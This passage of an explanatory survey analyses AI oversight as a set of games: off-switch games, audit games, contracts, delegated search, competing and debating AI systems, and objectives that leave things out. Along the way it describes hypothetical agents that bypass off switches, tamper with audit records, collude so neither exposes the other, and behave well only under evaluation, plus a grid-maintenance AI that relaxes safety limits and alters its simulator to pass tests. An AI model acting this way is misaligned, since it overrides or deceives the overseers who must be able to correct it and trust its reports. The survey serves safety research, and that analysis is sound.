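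The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot does better by acting at once. The break-even error rate is 20 per cent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game to the probabilities that the human is rational and that the action is better than switching off.

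Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much the probability of approval rises, on average, as the action gets better. A robot should wait for approval when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, but not when it is confident and the human is erratic. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

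Developers could try to make a robot defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful.

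The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists such a source among the conditions that weaken the result, along with irrational humans and overconfident agents. It also cites later work by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that infers an imperfect human's preferences and acts on them can serve that human better than one that obeys every order.

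### When both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational and gives both players the same payoffs. In this version, the AI sometimes bypasses the switch even when both players use the best possible pair of policies.

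In one example, an AI has code that may delete some files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the code runs, both players receive:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
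| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and no other pair of policies does as well. When the AI waits, the user can then infer that the code is modern.

The user benefits on average when this AI bypasses the switch. An overseer who values the ability to intervene for its own sake must therefore give up some expected payoff to keep that ability. Bypassing the switch also makes the AI's motives harder to judge, since a hostile system would do the same.

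If one side knows everything that the other knows, the players lose nothing by leaving the decision to the better-informed side. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI wait for the human's decision less often, as Garber and colleagues found. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In other cases, letting the AI send one extra message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the AI can report everything it has observed, the problem is solved, because the human can then make every decision without loss.

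Later work has tried to restore deference by changing the agent's objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and proposes a small set of separate utilities, which it argues are enough to guarantee that the agent accepts correction. One of them penalises actions that stop the off switch from working, so the agent values the switch directly, whether or not using it serves the human's other objectives.

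*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines the two-sided version of the problem with the choices from the Oversight Game. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, which makes the grasp worth −840 to the human operator. The operator can't see this. She believes there is a 30 per cent chance of danger and a 70 per cent chance that the grasp is safe and worth 430, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot shares her objectives, but it expects her to approve the grasp anyway, so it proceeds without asking and the shelf collapses.

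The operator could prevent the accident by treating any question from the robot as a warning and stopping the grasp. If there is a 50 per cent chance that her preferences are the ones described, the expected value of this policy before the robot inspects the shelf is 96 higher than that of never asking. But the robot gains by asking only if it expects her to respond, and she has reason to respond only if the robot reserves its questions for real danger.

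## Creating shared interests through payment, selection and competition

The warehouse robot and its operator want the same thing, and the accident happens only because they fail to coordinate. When an agent wants something different from its overseer, the overseer can try to change what the agent gains from good behaviour by paying for results, refusing work below a certain standard, or making several agents compete for influence. Economists and computer scientists have proved limits on the overseer's loss under each arrangement, but all the proofs make assumptions about what the agent wants, and a nearly opposed agent may not satisfy those assumptions.

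### Paying a share of the output

Many real contracts, such as sales commissions, pay a fixed share of the result, although textbook theory often recommends something more complicated. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, explains this by supposing that the overseer knows only some of the actions the agent can take. The agent's action has a cost to the agent and produces some output, possibly with an element of chance. The overseer sees only the output and pays according to it, and the payment can't be negative. The overseer suspects that the agent has other possible actions, so it judges each contract by the worst result those could bring about.

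Suppose that the overseer pays a share α of the output and knows of one action, with average output E and cost c. This action would earn the agent αE − c. The agent will choose an unknown action, with average output E′ and cost c′, only if it earns at least as much:

αE′ − c′ ≥ αE − c

Costs are never below zero, so αE′ must be at least αE − c. Dividing by α shows that the output E′ is at least E − c/α. The overseer keeps the remaining share of whatever the agent produces, so its guarantee is

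(1 − α)(E − c/α)

With E = 100, c = 25 and an agent's share of one half, the overseer is guaranteed 25. The known action would leave the overseer with 50. The worst case is an unknown action that costs the agent nothing and produces 50, because the agent then earns 25, the same as from the known action. One half is the best share in this example. A share of 40 per cent would guarantee 22.5, and 60 per cent would guarantee 23.3.

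Other kinds of contract can be much less safe. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 100, and the overseer offers a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 60. If the agent takes the known action, the overseer keeps 50, as before. But an unknown action might cost the agent nothing and produce 60 half the time and 0 otherwise. On average, it would earn the agent 25, the same as the known action after its cost, and leave the overseer with 5.

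Carroll proves that no contract with a fixed rule for payment has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The proof replaces any other contract with a linear contract. In the bonus example, the worst case lies on the line from no output and no payment to an output of 60 and a payment of 50, so the replacement pays five sixths of the output. The agent never receives less than under the bonus, so it has more to lose by choosing a poor action, and the overseer's guarantee rises from 5 to 11.7. Lowering the share to one half raises the guarantee to 25.

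Randomising can raise the guarantee further, as it did in the audit game. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly higher guarantee. Suppose the overseer flips a coin between shares of 40 and 50 per cent, and the agent sees the result before it acts. The free action that produces 50 leaves the overseer with 30 at the lower share and 25 at the higher one, an average of 27.5. A free action producing only 37.5 would leave the overseer with less at the lower share, but at the higher share the agent would prefer the known action and the overseer would get 50. The guarantee is therefore 27.5, provided that the coin doesn't affect which actions are available.

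Unlike the maximin value, v, Carroll's guarantee doesn't require a complete list of the agent's actions. But the overseer must know that the agent wants the payment and has no other reason to prefer low output. The overseer must also measure output correctly, because an agent that can make worthless work look valuable will collect its share of the apparent value.

### Paying an agent that values harm

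An agent that enjoys doing harm breaks the assumption that costs are never below zero. Suppose it values some harmful action at up to h in itself, measured in the same units as the payment. That action then has a cost of −h. By a short extension of Carroll's derivation, the guarantee becomes

(1 − α)(E − (c + h)/α)

At a share of one half, this is 10 when h is 15 and zero when h is 25. The overseer can recover part of the loss by offering a larger share:

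| Value of harm to the agent (h) | Guarantee at a share of 50% | Best share | Guarantee at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 63% | 13.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 71% | 8.6 |
| 75 | 0 | None helps | 0 |

At h = 75, the harm is worth as much to the agent as the entire surplus from the known action (100 − 25), so no share can guarantee the overseer anything. To use the formula, the overseer needs an upper limit on h, which may be no easier to find than an upper limit on the spread D.

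The possibility of large losses is a separate problem, even if h is zero. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero. If the agent could wreck a data centre and cost the overseer 1,000, the scale has to start at −1,000, and the contract must pay the agent a share of every unit above that. On this scale the known action produces 1,100. The best share is about 15 per cent, which pays the agent 166 for work worth 100. The guarantee is still about −207, so the overseer would do better not to use the agent.

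Payment has mixed results in the audit game. The nearly opposed agent gains 3 by complying when the overseer audits it and loses 7 by complying when the overseer trusts it. Suppose the overseer pays 1 whenever an audit finds compliance. If the agent cares about this payment only because it costs the overseer 1, the payment is worth 1 to it. If the agent wants the payment for some purpose of its own, it may be worth more. The audit rate at which the agent starts to comply falls as this value rises:

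| Value of the payment to the agent | Audit rate needed | Overseer's payoff if the agent complies | Overseer's payoff if it defects anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment offered | 0.70 | 5.20 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 4.82 | 3.82 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.25 | 2.10 |

The payment is worth making only if the agent values it at more than 2.5 times its cost to the overseer. Below that, the overseer spends more on rewards than it saves on audits. The better the scheme works, the fewer audits remain to protect the overseer if it has misjudged the agent.

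The limit of v + D explains the pattern and applies to any payment scheme, as long as the overseer includes the payments when it calculates v and D. For an agent that values the payment at 1, D is still 1, so no such scheme can help much. For an agent that values it at 10, D rises to about 5.5, and the agent is no longer nearly opposed. Payment can greatly improve the overseer's prospects only if the agent wants something that the overseer can provide at little loss to itself.

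A penalty would work better than a reward here. If the agent loses 4 whenever an audit finds a defection, it complies at an audit rate of 0.5, and the overseer gets 6.0 without imposing the penalty. But Carroll's model rules out negative payments, and an AI system may own nothing it could forfeit.

### Rejecting poor proposals

An overseer who can't pay the agent may still be able to reject its work. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies an agent that examines several candidate solutions and proposes one. The overseer sees only that proposal and can accept or reject it, and rejection gives both sides zero. A regulator is in this position when two companies propose a structure for their merger, because the companies know of other structures that might have been better for the public.

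To see how much the power to reject can achieve, suppose an agent examines ten candidates, each worth between 0 and 100 to the overseer, all values equally likely. The best of the ten is worth 90.9 on average. The agent's own value for a candidate is 101 minus the overseer's, so it ranks them in reverse order. If the overseer accepts any proposal, the agent proposes the worst candidate, which is worth 9.1 on average. If the overseer announces that it will reject anything worth less than 75, it gets about 78 on average.

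Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the overseer can always expect at least half the expected value of the best candidate if it sets the threshold at the median of the best candidate's value, so that at least one candidate passes half the time. In the example, this threshold is 93.3 and the overseer expects about 48. A lower threshold does better in this example, but the median rule's guarantee holds for every distribution of non-negative values. To set the threshold, the overseer must know how many candidates the agent examines and how likely they are to be valuable, but not the agent's preferences.

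For the proof, let θ be the threshold, and ignore ties. Some candidate passes half the time, and the overseer then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to its expected payoff. Candidates that pass may also be worth more than θ. For any one of them, there is at least a one-half probability that no other candidate passes, in which case the agent must propose it to get an acceptance. The overseer therefore also collects, on average, at least half of the total amount by which candidates exceed θ. The best candidate's expected value is at most θ plus the average of that total, so the overseer gets at least half of the best candidate's expected value.

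The argument comes from an older problem about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. A gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold expects at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance, a result called a prophet inequality. In delegated search, the agent's preferences order the candidates, and the agent's favourite acceptable candidate corresponds to the first prize the gambler would take.

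In general, no rule can guarantee the overseer more than half of what the best candidate is worth on average. Suppose nearly every candidate is worth about 1, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the set includes one worth 1,000. The best candidate is then worth about 2 on average. If the agent prefers the ordinary candidates, an overseer who accepts them gets about 1. An overseer who accepts only the rare candidate gets 1,000 about once in 1,000 times and nothing otherwise, which also averages about 1.

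If the agent's values are independent of the overseer's, the overseer can use a threshold to secure about 63 per cent of the expected value of the best option. An overseer who can also see how much the agent values its proposal can approach 74.5 per cent when there are many candidates, by demanding higher quality from proposals that the agent likes more. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider an agent that must spend resources to find out which options are feasible. A similar rule, adjusted for that spending, again secures half of what the overseer could have achieved by doing the search itself.

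All these results assume that the agent would rather have a proposal accepted than get nothing. The agent in the example meets this assumption, since even a candidate worth 100 to the overseer is worth 1 to the agent. Although it ranks the candidates in reverse, it does not count as nearly opposed to the overseer, because both sides prefer any acceptance to a rejection and D is 100, the full range of the overseer's payoffs.

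Now suppose the agent's value for a candidate is 50 minus the overseer's. The agent would rather propose nothing than a candidate worth more than 50 to the overseer. The best threshold is then about 32, and the overseer expects about 33, well below half of 90.9. More generally, the overseer's guarantee v is zero in this setting because the agent can always decline to propose anything, so the overseer can't expect more than D. D is 50 here, and it would be 10 if the agent's value were 10 minus the overseer's. If the agent is nearly opposed, the overseer keeps the status quo but gains little from the search.

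A bonus for accepted proposals could restore the missing preference. An extra 50 for each acceptance would make the first of these two agents willing to propose any candidate, and the guarantee of half the expected best would apply again, before subtracting the cost of the bonus. The overseer would still have to judge each proposal correctly, because a threshold gives no protection against a program that passes every test but contains a concealed flaw.

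### Competition among AI systems

An overseer who can't align any single agent might be able to use several agents that are misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models built by drug companies. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but also favors its company's drugs. No single model is trustworthy, but if every relevant company has a model, one company's gain in sales is another's loss. The commercial biases then cancel out in the average of the models' payoffs, leaving the doctor's objective.

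In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing everything relevant to it, and several AI systems have information that she lacks. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The key condition, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted average of the agents' payoffs, shifted by a constant, comes within ε of the user's payoff at every outcome:

| u − (q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + constant) | ≤ ε

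Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the agents' payoffs, and the weights q₁, q₂ and so on are zero or positive and add up to 1. Nobody needs to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

Each AI provider first commits to a rule for conversation, much as a company deploys a model with fixed weights. The user observes all the rules, questions the systems as she likes and then acts. The benchmark is the payoff she would get from a single system that fully shared her objective. Collina and colleagues prove that, if such a system could tell her enough to identify her best action, she gets at least this benchmark minus 2ε in every Nash equilibrium among the providers.

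To see why, suppose that one provider in any equilibrium switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use. The user then learns her best action and takes it, whichever provider switched. No provider gains by switching, since the original rules were an equilibrium, so the weighted average of the providers' gains can't be positive. This average is within 2ε of the user's own gain, so she gains at most 2ε and was already within 2ε of the benchmark before the switch.

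Two other theorems relax the requirement that one system could reveal the best action. In one, the user commits to reporting her beliefs honestly and to choosing better actions more often, though not always the best one. Her loss then includes terms for imperfect learning and imperfect choice, and the result also requires her information to overlap partly with the AI systems' information. In the other, she evaluates every system and then uses only the one that serves her best, so a provider that wants to influence her decision has to serve her better than its rivals do. The 2ε bound then holds without any assumption about the information.

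These results require competition. Collina and colleagues show that market alignment alone doesn't secure the best outcome if each provider ignores the others and chooses the rule it would use as a monopolist.

### Evidence for the market condition

The condition might hold because developers aim at the right objective and miss it in different directions. Collina and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and average zero, a large enough collection of models probably satisfies the condition. By their formula, 415 models are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability when there are 100 combinations of action and circumstance. Even then, the bound allows the user to lose up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. And if developers share training data and methods, their models may make the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

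Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of models can match a target. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 reworded versions of a prompt, with the original prompt's answers as the target. In a second test, the target was the average rating people had given films. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version on the ethical scenarios, and about 71 per cent less on the films. A simple average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single version. In a third test, combinations of nine language models matched individual respondents' answers to public opinion surveys better than any one model did.

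These tests support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts, but they measure average error, while the condition limits the error at every outcome. The theorems require somewhat less than the full condition, because the limit only has to hold at outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. Even so, the average error could be small while the error at one of those outcomes is large.

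The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one system, with up to six agents and between three and nine actions. In the worst equilibrium they found for each group of agents, the user's payoff sometimes equalled the predicted bound but never fell below it. Adding a second agent usually raised the user's payoff significantly. The agents were tables of payoffs, so the simulations check the theory's arithmetic more than they test how real AI systems compete.

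### Competition among nearly opposed agents

A group of nearly opposed agents can't satisfy the market condition in any useful way. Suppose an agent's spread D is smaller than the range of the user's payoffs. From the user's worst outcome to her best, her payoff u rises by the full range, but u + λw changes by at most D, so the agent's payoff w must fall. The agent therefore strictly prefers the user's worst outcome to her best. In the audit game, for example, the nearly opposed agent gets −0.5 from the overseer's worst outcome and −7.5 from the overseer's best.

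If every agent has this preference, so does every weighted average of them. The average therefore misstates the difference in payoff between the user's best and worst outcomes by more than the full range of her payoffs, so 2ε is larger than that range. The bound then allows a loss larger than any she could suffer, so it doesn't protect her, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't improve it. Competition cancels only the objectives on which agents disagree, so if all the available AI systems aim to escape oversight, that aim remains in the average.

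Competition may still help when the condition fails. If two agents both reveal everything they know, neither can change what the user learns by falling silent alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium even when both agents are fully hostile. But silence is also an equilibrium, because a hostile agent has no reason to help the user when the other doesn't. Hostile agents would prefer the silent equilibrium, which leaves the user no better off than if she had never consulted them.

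One well-aligned agent is enough to satisfy the condition, however hostile the others are, because that agent can take all the weight in the average. The user doesn't need to know in advance which agent it is, but she does need to see how each one will behave, and in the model she observes every provider's rule before choosing. Selection would fail with a real system that behaves well only while she is evaluating it.

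### Setting two agents against each other

Developers can also set AI systems against each other by rewarding one for exposing another's faults. Collina and colleagues compare their work with AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person picks the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty wins because lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the market model, by contrast, the competing providers want to influence what the user does, and they compete for her attention only as a means to that.

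Another design uses a zero-sum contest to find a stable plan for several players. A planner proposes an action for every player. A critic picks one player, sees that player's action and suggests a different one. A coin flip then determines whether the original or the altered plan is carried out. The planner receives the chosen player's payoff if it is the original, and the negative of that player's payoff if it is the altered plan. The critic always receives the negative of the planner's reward.

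Suppose the planner in the audit game proposes that the overseer trust and the agent comply. The critic picks the agent and suggests defection. The planner then gets −7.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of −3.5, so the critic earns 3.5, half of the 7 that the agent would gain by defecting. The planner can avoid an expected loss only by proposing a correlated equilibrium, a plan that no player wants to depart from. In the audit game the only such plan is the Nash equilibrium, which gives the overseer 4.8. The contest can therefore lead to a stable plan, but that plan is no better for the overseer than caution.

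The contest also works only if the two systems care about their rewards. Suppose both want to harm the overseer and each values the harm at h. Since their rewards add up to zero, they lose nothing as a pair by agreeing not to expose each other. Each will break the agreement only if the reward for doing so is worth more to it than h. The overseer therefore needs the same upper limit on h as it did when paying for output. If the systems can tamper with the rewards, the game may stop being zero-sum, and both could gain at the overseer's expense.

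### Agents that serve different people

The drug companies' models compete to influence one doctor, and she benefits. Competition can have the opposite effect when each agent acts for a different person. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* models this with people who each hand over a decision completely to an AI agent. In its main example, two self-driving cars choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road, and the cars' payoffs differ from their passengers':

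| First car / second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn / Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn / beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront / Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront / beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and their passengers get an average payoff of 2.5. The average would be 5 if the first car took the beachfront road, which it would do if it were given its own passenger's payoffs.

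*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* separates four things that affect how well people do. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's objectives match those of the person it serves, with both put on a common scale. Individual capability is how much of the payoff within its reach the agent obtains. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' objectives are, and collective capability is how well the agents work together despite their differences. The paper argues that good outcomes in general require success on all four. If an agent's objectives are nearly opposed to the overseer's, improving its capability alone can make things worse, because the overseer benefits less often from the agent's mistakes.

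The paper proves that people may lose almost everything they could have had, even if every agent fully shares its own person's objectives and always finds its best response. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each person 100 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 101 for defecting alone, two such agents both defect, and each person gets 1 instead of 100.

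## The case that closeness of objectives guarantees little

A sceptic can argue that close objectives guarantee little even with only one overseer and one agent. Near opposition keeps the overseer's payoff close to v, and near agreement can keep it close to the best outcome. But v may be very low, and the overseer may be wrong about its own payoffs. A capable agent may also reach outcomes where the two sides disagree far more than they seemed to.

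### One more action

Suppose the agent in the audit game can also tamper with the records, which gives the overseer a payoff of 1 whether it audits or trusts, and gives the agent −1. The sum u + w is 0 in both new cells, which is within the other cells' range of −0.5 to 0.5, so D is still 1 and the objectives are as close as before. But v falls from 4.8 to 1, because the overseer gets 1 at any audit rate if the agent tampers.

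When the agent could wreck the data centre, doing so was against its own interests. Here the agent prefers tampering to complying, which earns it −3.5 at best. It would prefer defecting to tampering only if the overseer audited less than about 8 per cent of the time, and the overseer would then get less than 0.5. The commitment value and the overseer's equilibrium payoff are therefore also 1. The interval from v to v + D still holds, but it now runs from 1 to 2.

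Giving the agent another action never raises v. For each of the overseer's strategies, an extra reply can't raise the minimum over the agent's replies, so it can't raise the highest of these minima either. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to Kalai and Kalai's condition that losing an option never raises a player's value. An overseer who claims a guarantee of 4.8 is therefore also claiming that no action missing from its list could leave it with less than that.

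Even an overseer who knew every action might need to shorten the list. It could bundle several actions into one, but this can also produce a wrong guarantee. If the overseer in the original audit game bundles compliance and defection in equal proportions, auditing seems to be worth 5 and trusting 4. It would conclude that constant auditing guarantees 5, when it guarantees only 4. Bundling them in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4 preserves the correct value of 4.8, but those are the proportions that a hostile agent would choose. Liu (2017) examined a bundling method introduced by Gale, Kuhn and Tucker and showed that the right proportions depend on optimal strategies in the original game. The overseer may therefore have to solve the original game before it can safely simplify it.

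### Errors in the overseer's own payoffs

The overseer may also misjudge its own payoffs, but if every error is small, the damage is small too. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) include a lemma in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* that the value of a zero-sum game changes by no more than the largest change in any entry of its payoff table.

Suppose that each payoff in the overseer's table is within η of the true one. The overseer calculates a guarantee of v̂ and plays the strategy that secures it. By the lemma, v̂ is at least v − η. The true expected payoff from any pair of strategies is also within η of its estimate, so the chosen strategy really guarantees at least v̂ − η. Putting the two steps together gives

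true guarantee ≥ v̂ − η ≥ v − 2η

For example, suppose the overseer's estimates for the audit game are each off by 0.5. It values audited compliance at 4.5, audited defection at 5.5, trusted compliance at 7.5 and trusted defection at 0.5. It then audits 87.5 per cent of the time and expects at least 4.875. Its actual guarantee is 4.5, which is 0.3 less than the correct strategy guarantees and well within the limit of 1.

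The overseer can lose the full 2η. If two policies are really worth 5.5 and 4.5 and the overseer estimates both at 5, it may pick the worse one and lose 1. A similar derivation shows that errors of this size change D by at most 2η, so the upper limit of v + D moves by at most 3η.

Equilibrium payoffs are less stable in general. An appendix to *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) describes two games with almost identical payoffs, each with a single coarse correlated equilibrium, but in opposite corners of the payoff table. In a simpler case, an agent chooses between an action worth 10 to the overseer and one worth 0. If the agent is almost indifferent, a tiny change in its payoffs determines whether the overseer gets 10 or 0, while v is 0 either way. In a nearly opposed game, the overseer's equilibrium payoff lies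 between v and v + D, which rules out large jumps of this kind.

The sceptic answers that η is the largest error anywhere in the table, so one bad entry can make the bound useless. Suppose the overseer valued a trusted defection at 0 because that is the typical payoff, but one in a hundred leads to a disaster worth −1,000. The correct entry is about −10, so η is 10 and the permitted loss is 20, more than the whole range of payoffs. With the correct entry, auditing 80 per cent of the time guarantees 2.8 and the best rate, 90 per cent, guarantees 4.4, so the actual loss is only 1.6. But an overseer who has never thought of the disaster can't calculate that. Accuracy in the other three cells doesn't help, because a hostile agent will choose the action that the overseer has misjudged.

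### Optimising an incomplete objective

Developers might try to avoid these problems by building an agent that nearly shares the overseer's objectives. By the earlier derivation, an overseer who moves first gets within C of its best outcome, where C measures the distance from full agreement. New actions don't weaken this guarantee as long as C stays the same. But adding outcomes can raise C and D and never lowers them, because the gap between the largest and smallest values on a list can't narrow as the list gets longer. A small C can therefore become large when the agent becomes able to reach new outcomes, even if what it wants hasn't changed.

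Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how this could happen. A person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

If the robot's work settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, but the system's objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. With illustrative starting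 values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the states compare as follows:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Best state for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best state by the system's objective | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system may pass through the designer's best state on the way to its own best state. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the designer also benefits at first and loses later.

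The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The main theorem concerns much larger losses and has two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to allow such a loss. When both hold, the person's utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the robot optimises it. If the first condition fails, there is some incomplete objective that a robot could pursue to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

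A small example shows how much the floor matters. Suppose two attributes, a and b, trade off one for one, so that a + b can't exceed 0, and the person's utility is

−2^(−a) − 2^(−b)

Each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the last. Utility is −2 when both attributes, *a* and *b*, are 0. A robot whose objective includes only *a* will push *b* to its floor. Utility falls to about −8 if that floor is −3, and to about −1,024 if it is −10.

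The theorem applies even if the objective omits one attribute out of a thousand, so an objective can look very close to the person's own and still be disastrous. But the conflict follows from the model's assumptions that every attribute draws on the same limited resources and that the robot never stops optimising.

The maximin policy is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in one its objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the included ones. The person can then include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and revise the choice at regular intervals. This helps as long as those attributes still matter more than the rest, the robot changes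 the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions, and it doesn't interfere with the revisions.

Another remedy is to make the robot leave omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard when they are numerous and unknown. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. In the example above, the person would choose ad revenue and well-being, the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value. With the other two held at 5, the system would raise the total from 18 to 20.

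### How much a developer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a developer would have to specify to make an objective safe when it rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. In one example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The developers could correct this fault once they knew of it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

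In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward for every outcome lies between −1 and 1. The "contemporary value" is the best average reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is the best average reward when a highly capable agent pursues an objective chosen with equally little information. Such an agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so the primordial value is usually much lower than the contemporary value. A catastrophe is an expected reward below a safety threshold set between the two.

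The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. Let t be the safety threshold, r the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it, and p the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × { t log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) log₂[(1 − t)/(1 − r)] }

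The part in braces grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for alternatives. The agent will aim for the attainable outcome its objective ranks highest, but the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. So the objective has to rank safe outcomes highly across a vast number of contingencies.

If t is 0.5 and r is 0.001, the part in braces is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A computer can store that easily, but a person comparing two outcomes supplies at most one bit per answer. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals, because identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. For it to take one terabyte, the chance that a random outcome is safe would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. The theorem proves that the requirement can be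 prohibitive, but whether it is depends on quantities nobody has measured.

The theorem also assumes that learning the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and that the true rewards are independent of what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is a limitation, since people can usually generalise from one case to similar ones. Their second theorem groups outcomes with the same reward into classes, assumes that rewards are unrelated across classes, and uses the probability of reaching a class in the formula. Marklund and colleagues argue that this probability could still be tiny if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But one class may almost always be attainable, such as the outcomes in which the agent shuts down without doing anything. A system that only shuts down isn't useful, but including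 this class brings p close to 1 and lowers the minimum in the example to about 4 bits, so the theorem no longer rules out a simple safe objective.

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities, for instance by keeping it close to a harmless starting policy or stopping its training early. They prove that even with very little information, some objective pursued with some limited amount of effort does better than the contemporary value, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are actually better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount of effort or how large the benefit would be. They also suggest that the agent keep learning what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective. They leave open whether AI systems behave as if they had a fixed objective once training ends, which is partly an empirical question.

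### Removing actions and limiting losses

Removing an action can raise v without changing anyone's objectives, just as adding one can lower it. Blocking the agent's access to the records raises the guarantee from 1 back to 4.8, and making defection impossible as well would raise it to 8. An imperfect safeguard against tampering can also be enough. Suppose a failed attempt exposes the agent and is worth 6 to the overseer, like an audited defection. If the safeguard stops at least 76 per cent of attempts, tampering leaves the overseer with at least 4.8 on average and no longer lowers the guarantee.

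An overseer can only block actions it has thought of. A stricter approach is to allow only approved actions, but an approved action may have uses that the overseer didn't foresee. To alter the simulator, the software agent at the electricity company needed only its normal permission to edit code.

The overseer can also limit how bad an unforeseen action could be, for example with backups, spending limits or equipment that the agent can't reach. Suppose the agent has an unlisted action with probability s, whatever the overseer does, and no outcome can be worth less than b. By a short derivation, the overseer can still guarantee at least

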